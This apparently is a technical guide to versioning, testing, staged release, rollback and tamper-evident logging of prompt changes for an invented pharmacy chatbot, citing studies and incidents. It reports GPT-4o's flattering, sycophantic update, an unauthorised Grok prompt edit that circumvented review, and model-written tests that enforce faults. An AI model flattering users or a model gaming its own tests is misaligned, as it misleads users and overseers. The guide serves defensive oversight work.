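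They also found that results can change when nobody has edited anything. Between March and April 2026, GPT-5.4's score on their insurance scenarios rose from 96.6% to 100% with the same prompt, test software and model alias. The pharmacy should therefore run versions 8 and 9 on the same day instead of comparing version 9 with last month's stored score. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen regression suite that runs automatically when the model, the prompt templates, the document search or a large part of the documents changes. That would catch a model change the company knows about, but a silent change behind an alias would need a scheduled run as well.

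The last step is to record the decision. The entry should include the reason for the edit, the name of whoever decided, the digests of both manifests, the test versions and the test results. If the pharmacist accepts a known failure, she should say why. The record should include rejected edits too, because another engineer will probably propose the same change later.

Langfuse recommends showing the approver a scored comparison with the live version as well as the text comparison. As of July 2026, its registry had no built-in approval step. On some paid plans, a company can protect the "production" label so that only administrators and owners can move it. This gives a similar guarantee if the pharmacist is one of them.

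### Testing replies that vary

Programmers often test software by comparing its output with a stored correct answer, character by character. This works for the code that joins the pharmacy's modules and for the order number that the model passes to the lookup tool. It fails for most replies, because "Please ask our pharmacist" and "Our pharmacist can advise you on that" are equally good answers and the model may give either. A similarity score wouldn't solve the problem, because "You can take two" and "You can't take two" have almost the same wording but opposite meanings. The regulated-software framework instead checks whether a new version has introduced factual errors, weakened refusals or leaked more sensitive information.

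Because replies vary randomly, one good reply also proves little. If version 9 makes the assistant confirm a dose in 5% of its replies to a question, a single run will miss the fault 95% of the time. Twenty runs have a 64% chance of revealing it, and even 20 good replies are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Reliable testing therefore takes many runs, which the pharmacy should reserve for questions where a bad answer could hurt someone.

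Repeating a test also shows whether a wrong answer was chance or a consistent error. Simpson and colleagues ran the seven failed spacecraft scenarios ten times each and got 70 wrong answers, which rules out chance as the main explanation. But asking 20 questions ten times each is a weaker test than asking 200 different questions, because replies to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, and customers will ask about things that none of the 20 questions covers.

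### Graders and their versions

A pharmacist could read a few hundred replies for an important release, but not for every minor edit. Teams therefore often use a second language model as a grader. It receives the question, the reply and instructions such as "Fail any reply that suggests or confirms a dose", and returns a verdict or a score.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten models as graders, each with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each of the 60 graders was given the verified answers to difficult questions and marked 600 responses as correct or incorrect. Their average accuracy was 96.5%. This probably overstates their accuracy, because the researchers treated the graders' own majority verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of them agreed, which covered 553 of the 600 responses. A pharmacy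 grader would also find it harder to mark answers to questions with no single verified answer.

The grader's design affected its leniency but rarely its accuracy. The researchers define leniency as the share of a grader's errors that pass a bad answer. Detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models shifted it by up to 56.1 points. A grader that is right 96.5% of the time makes about 7 errors on 200 replies. If changing the grader shifted leniency by the full 56.1 points, the number of passes would change by about 8, or 4% of the replies, even if the pharmacy's rules and the assistant's replies stayed the same.

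Rewording a grader's instructions can change its verdicts too. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 graders 880 items under two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. On all four tasks, the graders' verdicts were less consistent between the two wordings than when the same wording was repeated, and on two tasks the drop met the study's threshold for practical importance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) concludes, from a test on only ten questions, that the grader is the model and prompt together.

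*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), however, found that removing the list of valid scores from a grader's prompt moved about 30% of the scores by one point but left overall agreement with human scores largely stable. Both results can be true because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The changes still matter in a regression test, where the pharmacy wants to know which replies got worse. If different graders scored versions 8 and 9, some of the apparent damage would come from the change of grader.

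A grader therefore needs a manifest like the assistant's, with the digest of its prompt, its model's name, its settings and, though it is easy to forget, the code that reads its verdicts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of graders debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But their software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first verdict, and it didn't save the raw text. They acknowledge that they therefore couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. When the pharmacy changes its grader, it can run the new one on stored replies from both versions to see how much the change of grader alone moves the results.

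A grader can be biased even if it is kept fixed. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives an example similar to an edit to the tone rule. A student adds two dozen rules on plain writing to a system prompt, and a grader gives 60 outputs from each version a score out of 25. The scores show no clear difference between the versions (−0.08 points, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98). The new prompt is actually 1.5 points better, but it also makes the replies shorter, and the grader is biased towards longer ones.

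Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference. People grade a random sample of the outputs, and the software measures how far the grader's scores differ from the human ones. It uses that difference to correct the result for the whole set, and widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in the correction. With 15 human grades per version, the corrected gain was 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The data are synthetic, and Arawjo set the bias to cancel the true gain almost exactly. Over 60 random repeats, the correction reversed the conclusion only about 63% of the time, so 15 human grades are barely enough, and he recommends at least 30.

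Asking the same grader several times is a poor substitute for human grades. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a small Qwen model chose the better of two answers 46.3% of the time with one vote and only 48.2% with the majority of five, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Similarly, the pharmacy shouldn't grade replies about doses with the same model and policy as its output filter, because a reply that gets past the filter would probably get past the grader too.

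### How many questions the test needs

Both versions answer the same questions, so the pharmacy can compare them question by question. Let n be the number of questions, b the number that version 8 got wrong and version 9 gets right (fixed), and c the number that version 8 got right and version 9 gets wrong (broken). The gain in accuracy is

(b − c)/n

and the estimated variance of this gain is

(b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³.

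The variance follows from giving each question a score of +1 if fixed, −1 if broken and 0 if unchanged. The average of these scores is (b − c)/n and the average of their squares is (b + c)/n. The variance of a single score is the second average minus the square of the first, and dividing this by n gives the variance of the average score. An approximate 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of its variance.

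Suppose version 9 really makes the assistant worse by 3 percentage points, fixing 2% of questions and breaking 5%. The table shows a typical result for two sizes of test. The last row gives the chance that the test detects the drop, meaning that the whole interval falls below zero.

| | 200 questions | 1,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed (b) | 4 | 20 |
| Broken (c) | 10 | 50 |
| Measured gain | −3.0 points | −3.0 points |
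| 95% interval | −6.6 to +0.6 points | −4.6 to −1.4 points |
| Chance of detecting the drop | about 36% | about 95% |

With 200 questions, the pharmacy would usually find no significant difference and could release a version that gives 30 more bad replies per thousand. It would need about 600 questions to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting that increase.

Pairing the answers already narrows the interval a good deal. If two separate groups of 200 questions had produced scores of 90% and 87%, the interval would be 6.2 points on either side of the gain, compared with 3.6 here. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two methods on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions. The number of questions needed still depends heavily on how often the two versions disagree.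 In one of the paper's examples, telling a 65% model from a 60% model takes 1,028 questions because the two often fail on different ones. Applying a textbook adjustment for pairing to the output of three common calculators gives 515, about half the number needed.

The formula is also unreliable when few answers change. If version 9 fixed nothing and broke nothing on 20 questions, the variance would be zero and the interval would have no width, implying complete certainty that the two versions are equally good. For tests of 15 to 100 questions, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which in effect adds one imaginary fixed question and one imaginary broken question. In this example it gives about 13 points either way. He also shows that someone who picks the highest bar by eye from eight prompts tested on 20 support tickets misses the best prompt 43% of the time.

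A company also has to decide whether the gate should block only edits shown to be worse, or release only edits shown not to be much worse. Under the first rule, a smaller test lets more bad edits through. Under the second, the pharmacy could require the lower end of the interval to be above, say, −2 points. Version 9 would fail that requirement at either test size. But so would a harmless edit that fixed 7 of 200 questions and broke 7 others, since its interval would run from −3.7 to +3.7. With 1,000 questions and 35 changes in each direction, the interval would run from −1.6 to +1.6, and the edit would pass. The stricter rule therefore needs a large test, or it will block harmless edits too.

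Grouping the questions takes less work than writing hundreds more. *CASPER* (2026), which proposes an automated way to choose groups, cites an earlier argument that single cases are too erratic for tracking regressions and that one overall score is too coarse. If all 10 broken questions in the smaller test came from the 80 about doses, that group's score would drop by 12.5 points, with an interval for the change from about −20 to −5, and the drop would be easy to notice. The pharmacy should choose its groups before seeing the results. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

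### A simulated gate for credit screening

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, measured what a gate does when software proposes the changes. He simulated a compliance check in a lender's credit process. Each of 23,000 cases involves a company with an owner whose name matches an official list, a news report or a register of political figures. The original rule flags a case if that type of match counts and the owner holds at least 25% of the company at the first layer of ownership. Partway through, a supervisor reinterprets the rule by raising the threshold, excluding some types of match, or requiring the stake to be calculated along the whole chain of ownership. Akhtyamov ran each of these three reinterpretations ten times at each of three degrees of severity, for 90 runs in all.

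After the reinterpretation the old check flags too many cases, and the software searches for a repair. It can edit one threshold or clause, or replace the whole check with another from a library. A candidate has to pass both parts of an admission rule:

- On past cases where the error in question is possible, the paired gain must be positive with its whole 95% interval above zero. The formula is the one given above.
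- Among past cases that the current check gets right, the candidate may get at most 0.5% wrong.

The software proposed 7,449 candidates, and the gate admitted 144. It rejected 5,640 because they showed no significant gain and 1,665 because they broke too many cases that had been handled correctly. None of the 144 increased errors on a second set of past cases that the gate had not used.

Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simpler test that admitted a candidate if it made fewer visible errors in the latest 500 cases. This admitted 550 changes, of which 309 were harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the final check missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of ten runs it missed 79.7% on average, though its false-alarm rate was as low as the correct rule's. This happened because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so a check that stopped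 flagging people appeared to make no mistakes.

One rejected candidate shows why the gate needs both parts. It would have stopped counting matches with the official list. On 4,561 past cases that the check should have cleared, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4. That lowered the false-alarm rate by 6.2 percentage points (interval 5.5 to 6.9), so the candidate easily passed the first part. But it would have broken 864 of the 6,696 cases (12.9%) that the check had been getting right, because listed owners with large stakes would have got through. The software later proposed calculating the stake along the whole chain. That lowered the false-alarm rate by 26.3 percentage points and broke only 21 correct cases (0.31%), so the gate admitted it.

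The result depended on up-to-date labels. When Akhtyamov kept the correct answers from before the reinterpretation, the gate rejected all 8,490 candidates, including 470 instances of the exactly correct repair, because a correct repair creates errors when scored against the old answers. In the main experiment, he produced the labels by applying the new rule to the stored facts of each past case. At a real lender, someone in compliance would have to write that rule as code, and a mistake in the code would steer every later repair towards the wrong target.

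The pharmacy would have the same problem if its policy changed to let the assistant quote the dose printed in a product's leaflet. Tests with the old expected answers would mark each permitted quotation as a failure, and the gate would block every edit that implemented the policy. The pharmacist has to update the expected answers first and record that as a separate change. If the tests also name the policy they come from, the pharmacist can search for the ones to revise.

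A strict tolerance also blocked some good changes. In the most severe version of the ownership-chain reinterpretation, the correct repair changed so many outcomes that random noise pushed it over the 0.5% limit. The gate blocked it 24 times, and only 5 of the 10 runs recovered. With a 1% limit, all 10 recovered. The gate admitted no harmful changes at either limit, so this doesn't show that 1% is safe. On a test as small as the pharmacy's, 0.5% of the correct answers would be less than one question, so a single unlucky reply could block an edit unless the pharmacy repeated the questions that appeared to break.

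All the data are synthetic, and no language model took part. A fixed rule with a 2% random error rate stood in for the agent, and the proposals came from a random search through a short list of options that included the right answer. Akhtyamov calls his finding of no harmful admissions weak because the audit cases were every second case from the same stream, labeled by the same rule. An edit that passes on one half will nearly always pass on the other. He also changed only one check at a time, so the experiment could not reveal faults that appear only when several edits combine. The difference between the gated and ungated runs is stronger evidence, although its size depends on his assumption that analysts audit only 5% of cleared cases.

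### Who approves changes that software proposes

Akhtyamov did not simulate human approval, and some designs mostly omit it. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) describes a support assistant in which a language model reviews each session and proposes edits to the instructions. Each edit goes live immediately. The system keeps it if average user ratings over the following sessions rise by at least 0.05 stars and the gain is statistically significant. Otherwise, the model gets one attempt at a repair before the system restores the earlier text. Administrators monitor the process and can veto an edit within a set period.

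Costa reports that he resolved support tickets several times faster with the tool, but he was the only operator in the study, so his result is weak evidence of what would happen with the public. At the pharmacy, this gate would have the same weakness as the ungated runs in the credit simulation. A customer who wants to hear that two tablets are fine may well give five stars to a reply that says so. Customers would also receive the new wording before anyone had checked it.

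Requiring a person's approval need not be slow. Akhtyamov's gate evaluated about 83 candidates per run and admitted between one and two on average, never more than four. A compliance officer who reviewed only the admitted candidates would have had little to read. A language model that writes free text might produce more candidates that pass, some of them by luck, since a candidate with no real effect has about a 1 in 40 chance of showing a significant gain. Testing on a further set of questions, withheld from the software that proposes the changes, would remove most of those that passed by luck before they reached the officer.

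The approval an edit needs should depend on how much harm it could do and whether the tests would catch that harm. The pharmacy could let software adjust the tone rule whenever an edit passes every test, including the dose questions, and have someone review the week's changes on Friday. The chief pharmacist should approve every change to the medicines rule, the dosage policy or the input filter's threshold, because a rare failure there could injure someone and may not appear in several hundred test questions.

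The software that proposes edits should not control the tests, the expected answers, the grader or the tolerance, no matter who approves the edits. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes the problem in ordinary code, where test generators based on language models treat the new code as correct and repair or discard any test that fails on it. If the code contains a fault, the resulting tests enforce the fault, and they fail when a developer later fixes it. Similarly, if a model wrote both version 9 and its tests, it could record "Yes, that's two a day" as the expected answer. A model can still draft test questions, since customers phrase things in more ways than one pharmacist will think of, but the pharmacist should decide what counts as a correct reply.

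## Releasing a change and reversing it

Suppose the chief pharmacist has approved version 9 of the medicines rule. The pharmacy now has two complete manifests, identified by their hashes. H1 lists version 8 and describes what customers are using today, and H2 lists version 9. The label "production" is a movable name that points to one stored manifest, currently H1. Someone releases the change by moving the label to H2, and can roll it back by moving the label to H1 again. Neither step edits a file, so a rollback restores the old bytes exactly, and nobody has to retype a rule in a hurry.

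The pharmacy's server reads the label, fetches the manifest it points to, and then fetches each part by its digest. A digest always refers to the same bytes, so only the label can be out of date.

A label in a registry may cover less than a manifest does. In Langfuse, a label points to one version of one prompt, so the output filter's policy would be a separate entry with its own label. Releasing a new rule and a new filter policy together would require moving two labels, and a server that fetched its text between the two moves would get one new text and one old one. The pharmacy could avoid this by storing the manifest as its own entry and using only that entry's label.

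A product that runs on several models needs a manifest and a label for each. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a problem that can arise without them. In April 2026 the company released Opus 4.7, a rather wordy model, and added a line limiting the length of replies to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code. The line also reached people using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A later evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus models, and Anthropic removed the line after four days. It has since added guidance that a change meant for one model should apply only to that model.

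### Releasing to a few customers first

The regression gate covers only the questions someone thought to ask. In a staged rollout, the pharmacy sends a small share of live chats to H2 and leaves the rest on H1. Langfuse's example is a 90/10 split. As of July 2026, Langfuse did not split the traffic itself, so the application had to choose a version at random. The sample code makes a new choice for each reply, so a pharmacy customer could get version 8 in one reply and version 9 in the next. The pharmacy's software should instead choose once per chat.

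If a failure occurs in a fraction p of chats, the chance that it appears at least once in n chats is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies this to a failure that occurs in 1 of 2,000 chats, such as the assistant confirming a dose. The middle column assumes that staff recognise every failure when it appears, and the last column assumes that they recognise one in ten.

| Chats on the new version | Chance of noticing the fault if staff recognise every failure | Chance if they recognise one in ten |
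| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 39% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

If the pharmacy sent 10% of its 2,500 daily chats to the new version, that version would handle 250 chats a day. It would reach 1,000 chats in four days and 10,000 in forty.

The slow pace also limits the damage. Whatever the size of the rollout, the pharmacy has to see a fault at least once before it can react, but more failures follow while staff work out what has happened. If that takes a day, a fault in 1 of 20 chats produces 125 bad replies under a full release and about 12 under a 10% share. The fault in 1 of 2,000 chats produces, on average, roughly one bad reply under a full release and a tenth of one under a 10% share. Staging therefore helps most with common faults. For rare and dangerous ones, the pharmacy would do better to have a pharmacist read every reply about doses during the first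 week.

Comparing complaint rates takes a long time too. Suppose customers normally complain after 1% of chats, and version 9 raises that to 1.5%. The pharmacy would need four or five thousand chats on the new version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take more than two weeks at a 10% share. The two versions get different questions from live customers, so the pharmacy can't pair their answers as it did in its tests.

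The comparison is even harder when several changes overlap. In March and April 2026, Claude Code's users complained about three separate changes, each affecting different traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic found that their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first it couldn't easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It now promises a gradual rollout for any change that might make the agent less capable, along with a soak period, which is a wait that gives slow faults time to show.

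Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public gets, instead of the one it uses to test new features. If the pharmacy's employees try the assistant before customers do, they should use H2 itself, not a test copy with extra features.

### Restoring the whole manifest

Suppose version 6 of the output filter blocked any draft that gave a number of tablets. It would have blocked the order quantities that version 9 of the medicines rule allows, so the engineers wrote version 7 of the filter, which blocks only advice on how many tablets to take. They tested the new rule and filter together and released both in H2.

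A week later the new rule causes trouble, and someone restores version 8 of the rule but leaves the filter alone. The old rule is now running with the new filter, a pair nobody has tested. Version 8 ran for months without incident, but it ran behind the stricter filter 6. If the model occasionally told a customer by mistake that she had "20 tablets for ten days", filter 6 caught it, while filter 7 might let it through as an order quantity. Moving the label back to H1 restores the old rule and the old filter together. If all six of the pharmacy's parts had changed, the old and new versions could be combined in 64 ways, and the tests would have covered two of them.

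Restoring the whole manifest also removes any good changes that came with the bad one, which is a reason to make releases small. If the pharmacy finds a fault only after it has released H3 with a better input filter, going back to H1 would lose that filter. The pharmacy can instead build a new manifest, H4, with the old rule, its matching output filter and the newer input filter. H4 is a new configuration and needs its own tests, even though every file in it has been live before. If the fault is dangerous, the pharmacy can run H1 while it tests H4.

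A manifest can also depend on things it doesn't list. H1 includes the description of the order-lookup tool but not the tool's code. If the engineers have since changed the tool to require a postcode, a model using the restored description will omit the postcode and its requests will fail. The pharmacy should either list the tool's version in the manifest or keep the tool compatible with every manifest it might restore.

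### Cached copies and open conversations

Moving a label takes an instant, but servers take time to pick up the change. By default, Langfuse's software keeps a copy of a prompt on each server for 60 seconds. When the next request arrives after that, the server still uses the old copy while it fetches the new one in the background. A server that has been idle all night could therefore answer the first customer of the morning using a rule that the pharmacy withdrew the evening before.

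If a server cannot reach the registry, it keeps using its cached copy. This keeps the assistant working during an outage, but a rollback won't reach that server. The pharmacy can shorten the cache time or turn caching off, but replies will be slower. The pharmacy should also be able to switch the assistant off without going through the registry.

If a customer is in the middle of a chat under H1 when the pharmacy releases H2, the software can finish the chat under H1 or switch to H2 at the next message. Finishing under H1 keeps the answers consistent and makes the log easier to read, so it suits ordinary improvements. When the pharmacy rolls back a change for safety reasons, it should switch every open chat immediately.

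After a rollback, the conversation history still contains the replies the model gave under the withdrawn rules. If one of those replies confirmed a dose, the next assembled prompt will include it, and the model may repeat it. The safest course is to close the affected chats and ask those customers to start again.

One of the Claude Code faults affected sessions in a similar way. In March 2026 Anthropic made a change meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it again on every later turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this in a new version of the program on 10 April. A session left running in the old version would presumably have kept the fault until the user restarted it.

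### What a rollback does not undo

| What remains | Invented example | What the pharmacy can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies already sent | A customer has read that two tablets at once are fine | Find every chat that ran under H2 and contact the customers at risk |
| Actions already taken | The assistant has used a new tool to cancel an order | Reinstate the order, if it is still possible |
| Stored memories | The assistant has saved the note "Takes two tablets at once, confirmed" | Delete or review every note written under H2 |
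| Models trained on the outputs | Engineers have used H2 chats to train the next input filter | Remove those chats and train again |

Replies about doses are the most urgent, because a customer may act on one within minutes. Tools that change something need more caution at release than tools that only look things up. The pharmacy might have an employee confirm each cancellation that a new configuration proposes during its first week.

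A stored memory can bring back behaviour that a rollback removed, since the software adds the memory to the customer's later prompts. Comparing modules won't reveal the problem, because the memory isn't in any of them. If the software saves H with each memory, staff can find the suspect ones with a single search. Engineers can also use H to exclude the affected chats, and customers' ratings of them, from later training data.

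### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT shows how far a prompt edit can correct a fault in a model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

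In its early assessment, OpenAI traced the model's flattery to training. One change had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, which trains the model to produce higher-rated responses more often. These ratings can favour agreeable answers. A new system prompt could tell the model not to flatter people but would leave the trained weights unchanged.

The old system prompt may also have contributed. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had since "found an antidote". Willison compared leaked copies from before and after the fix, and the earlier one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference over the conversation. If that instruction had been the only cause, Sunday's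 edit should have been enough. OpenAI still replaced the model, which suggests that the edit left part of the problem, though the company may have preferred a model whose behaviour it already knew. In its first post on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned further work on both training and system prompts.

OpenAI wrote the Sunday prompt for the new model, then restored the old model two days later. Neither post includes the system prompt that the restored model received. If OpenAI kept the Sunday prompt, it was running a new combination of model and prompt, as the pharmacy was with its old rule and new filter.

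A slower rollout would probably not have caught the problem. OpenAI had already tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because users had responded well. In terms of the table above, OpenAI had plenty of exposed chats but was not recognising the failures in them, and more chats would have brought more thumbs-up. It has since said it will block a launch over concerns like the testers' even when the measurements look good.

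### Who can move the label

Anyone who can move the production label can change what every customer reads, so the pharmacy should limit who can move it. Langfuse's protected labels help, but any administrator or owner can still move one alone or turn off the protection in the project's settings. An owner could therefore write a new medicines rule and release it without anyone else seeing it first.

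The pharmacy needs a further check to prevent people from approving their own edits. Its release software could require the chief pharmacist's signature on H2 and refuse a manifest signed by the person who wrote the edit. If she proposes a change herself, a second pharmacist signs. The record of label moves should also identify the person who made each move. Langfuse's audit log gives the user or the API key (a password that programs use), so if five engineers share one key, the log cannot show which of them moved the label.

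An emergency such as OpenAI's Sunday night may not leave time for these checks, and a team without a fast official procedure will be tempted to improvise one. The pharmacy could let the engineer on duty take two actions alone at any hour, because neither shows customers new wording: moving the label back to a manifest that the pharmacist approved in the past month, and replacing the assistant with the fixed referral.

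Even at night, new wording should still need a second person's approval and a run of the 80 dose questions, which software can finish in minutes. The edit gets its own manifest and log entry like any other, and the chief pharmacist reviews it the next morning. If emergency edits become frequent, the ordinary process is probably too slow.

### The unauthorised edit to Grok in May 2025

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had a review process for prompt changes, and someone got around it. In May 2025 the Grok account on the social network X began to answer unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat reprinted xAI's explanation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that its existing code review for prompt changes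 "was circumvented". It did not name the person, describe the edit in detail or explain how it got through. The Decoder reported that xAI had restored the previous prompt.

It was the second such edit that year. In February, users who asked Grok for its prompt found an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that xAI reverted it as soon as people pointed it out and that "the system is working as it should". The open prompt did help users find the edit after release, but the system hadn't stopped an employee from releasing it without approval.

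After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

The evidence on the first promise is mixed. Newsday found prompts on GitHub on the day of the announcement, and Willison (2025) linked to a change xAI published there in July. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency*, a November 2025 survey of AI companies, described the releases as regular and listed prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X. But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that a line xAI blamed for a separate incident in July was missing from the published history, and he called the company's manual publishing process inadequate. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks code projects, showed that the last update was six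 months old. This third-party evidence is weak, but it would be surprising if xAI had not changed Grok's prompts for half a year.

Published prompts don't let outsiders check whether the other two promises were kept. The text of a change on GitHub doesn't show whether a second person reviewed the change or whether anyone was watching Grok's answers that night.

A review process protects customers only if every change to production must go through it. xAI has not said how the change in May bypassed review, but the pharmacy can list the ways someone could change its prompts without opening the file that the chief pharmacist reviews. An engineer with server access could edit the text there, a developer could change the backup prompt inside the application, or someone could move the label of a shared module that the medicines rule includes.

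To close these gaps, the pharmacy can let only its release software write to the production label and the servers. Each server can check the manifest's signature and the digests of its parts before using them, and reject anything that fails. Every minute, a separate program can compute H from the text each server is actually sending and compare it with the approved value. It would report an edit made at 3:15 a.m. by 3:16, before many customers had seen the result. An engineer who can change this program could still defeat the check, so changes to it also need a second person's approval.

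## Recording what ran and tracing a behaviour to a rule

Suppose the customer who asked about order 4471 complains three weeks later. The pharmacy has kept every manifest and knows when each label moved, but it can't tell from these which rules produced her reply. For a minute or more after a release, some servers run the old configuration while others run the new one, and a staged rollout keeps both in use for weeks. The pharmacy needs a record that the server wrote when it answered her.

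Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a similar complaint about an invented bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was serving customers, which prompt templates and sampling settings were in use, and who had approved them, including any emergency fixes. In many companies, investigators would have to piece this together from experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

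### The record for one request

The table shows what the pharmacy's server might write for the question about order 4471. Symbols again stand in for real digests.

| Field | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:32:07 UTC |
| Manifest digest | H |
| Model requested | main-model-2026-08-14 |
| Model named in the provider's response | main-model-2026-08-14 |
| Input filter | Version 3, score 0.08, threshold 0.5, allowed |
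| Assembled prompt, first call | p1 |
| Tool call and result | Order lookup for 4471; result t1 |
| Assembled prompt, second call | p2 |
| Draft reply | q1 |
| Output filter | Version 6, cites sentence D3 of the policy, replaced the draft |
| Reply delivered | h7, the fixed referral |

The entries p1, p2, t1 and q1 are digests of texts that the pharmacy stores separately for privacy. The staff can also use H to look up who approved the configuration and which tests it passed.

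The log should record the version each guard reports, even though H already covers guard versions, because a guard often runs as a separate service and might still be on version 5 when the manifest lists version 6. If a guard doesn't respond in time, the log should show "no verdict", because a missing entry could look like an approval.

The full text of a model's replies is worth keeping as well as the verdicts on them. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes software that screens genome-editing plans for biological hazards. For one test of language models, the team kept the verdicts its program had extracted from the responses but not the responses themselves, so nobody can now check whether the program extracted the verdicts correctly.

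Researchers disagree about whether to log a model's written reasoning too. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a framework for banks that use AI agents, requires it in the record of every call. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) leave it out and record only the action that the model proposed. They argue that reasoning text varies between model versions and raises privacy concerns, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that stated reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how the model reached its output. An engineer at the pharmacy could use it as a hint about which rule to test, but not as proof that the rule caused the reply.

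A log is much easier to search when it uses separate fields instead of free text. In tests on artificial data, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for events involving a particular guard decision. All the results of a query on the structured fields were relevant, compared with 1.3% of the results of a text search. Their recorder added 512 bytes and a median of 48 microseconds per event. If each of the pharmacy's 2,500 daily chats produced eight events, the log would grow by about 10 megabytes a day.

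### Common field names

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, so that one company's tools can read another's logs. Its conventions for generative AI are unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and they still had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August.

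The field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which dates from around that move, covers much of the table above. It includes the model requested and the model that responded (for example, "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613"), sampling settings, tool results and evaluation scores. It has a field for a prompt's name, but no fields for the prompt's version or digest or for a guard's verdict. The newer repository may add these. Until it does, the pharmacy can record H in a custom field or in the standard field for an agent's version.

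Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* describes the OpenTelemetry package's format for guard results, which has fields for the policy's identifier, name and version, the decision and a risk score from 0 to 1. Only the risk's category and severity are compulsory. A guard could leave out the policy version and still meet the format, so the pharmacy's software should reject any result without one.

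### Chaining the records

An engineer who caused the bad reply might want to alter its record. A hash chain makes that harder, because the digest of each record also covers the digest before it. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the records in canonical form, the software computes

dᵢ = SHA-256(dᵢ₋₁ + rᵢ),

where the plus sign again means joining and d₀ is a fixed starting value, such as 32 zero bytes. It stores each dᵢ beside its record. To check the log, another program repeats the calculation from the beginning and compares the results with the stored digests. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a log of this kind for data analysis, points out that the check also identifies the event at which the chain fails.

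The table shows how this works for a log with five records.

| Tampering | Result of recomputing the chain |
| --- | --- |
| Someone changes a word in record 3 | Mismatch at d₃ |
| Someone changes record 3 and replaces d₃ to match | Mismatch at d₄, which depends on the old d₃ |
| Someone deletes record 3 | Mismatch at d₄ |
| Someone swaps records 3 and 4 | Mismatch at the first record out of place |
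| Someone deletes records 4 and 5 | No mismatch |
| Someone changes record 3 and replaces d₃, d₄ and d₅ | No mismatch |
| The software never writes a record of the request | No mismatch |

Deleting the tail goes undetected because the first three records still form a valid chain. A full rewrite goes undetected because anyone can recompute the SHA-256 hashes. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops an intruder who can edit the file but doesn't have the key, though not the log's owner, who has both. *BioFirewall* acknowledges this weakness in its release, where one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it.

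The usual remedy is to store the latest digest and the number of records so far somewhere the owner can't change them. If the pharmacy stores d₅ and the number 5 this way at noon, an auditor can detect any later deletion or rewrite of those five records. If the pharmacy did this every hour, it could change at most the last hour of records unnoticed.

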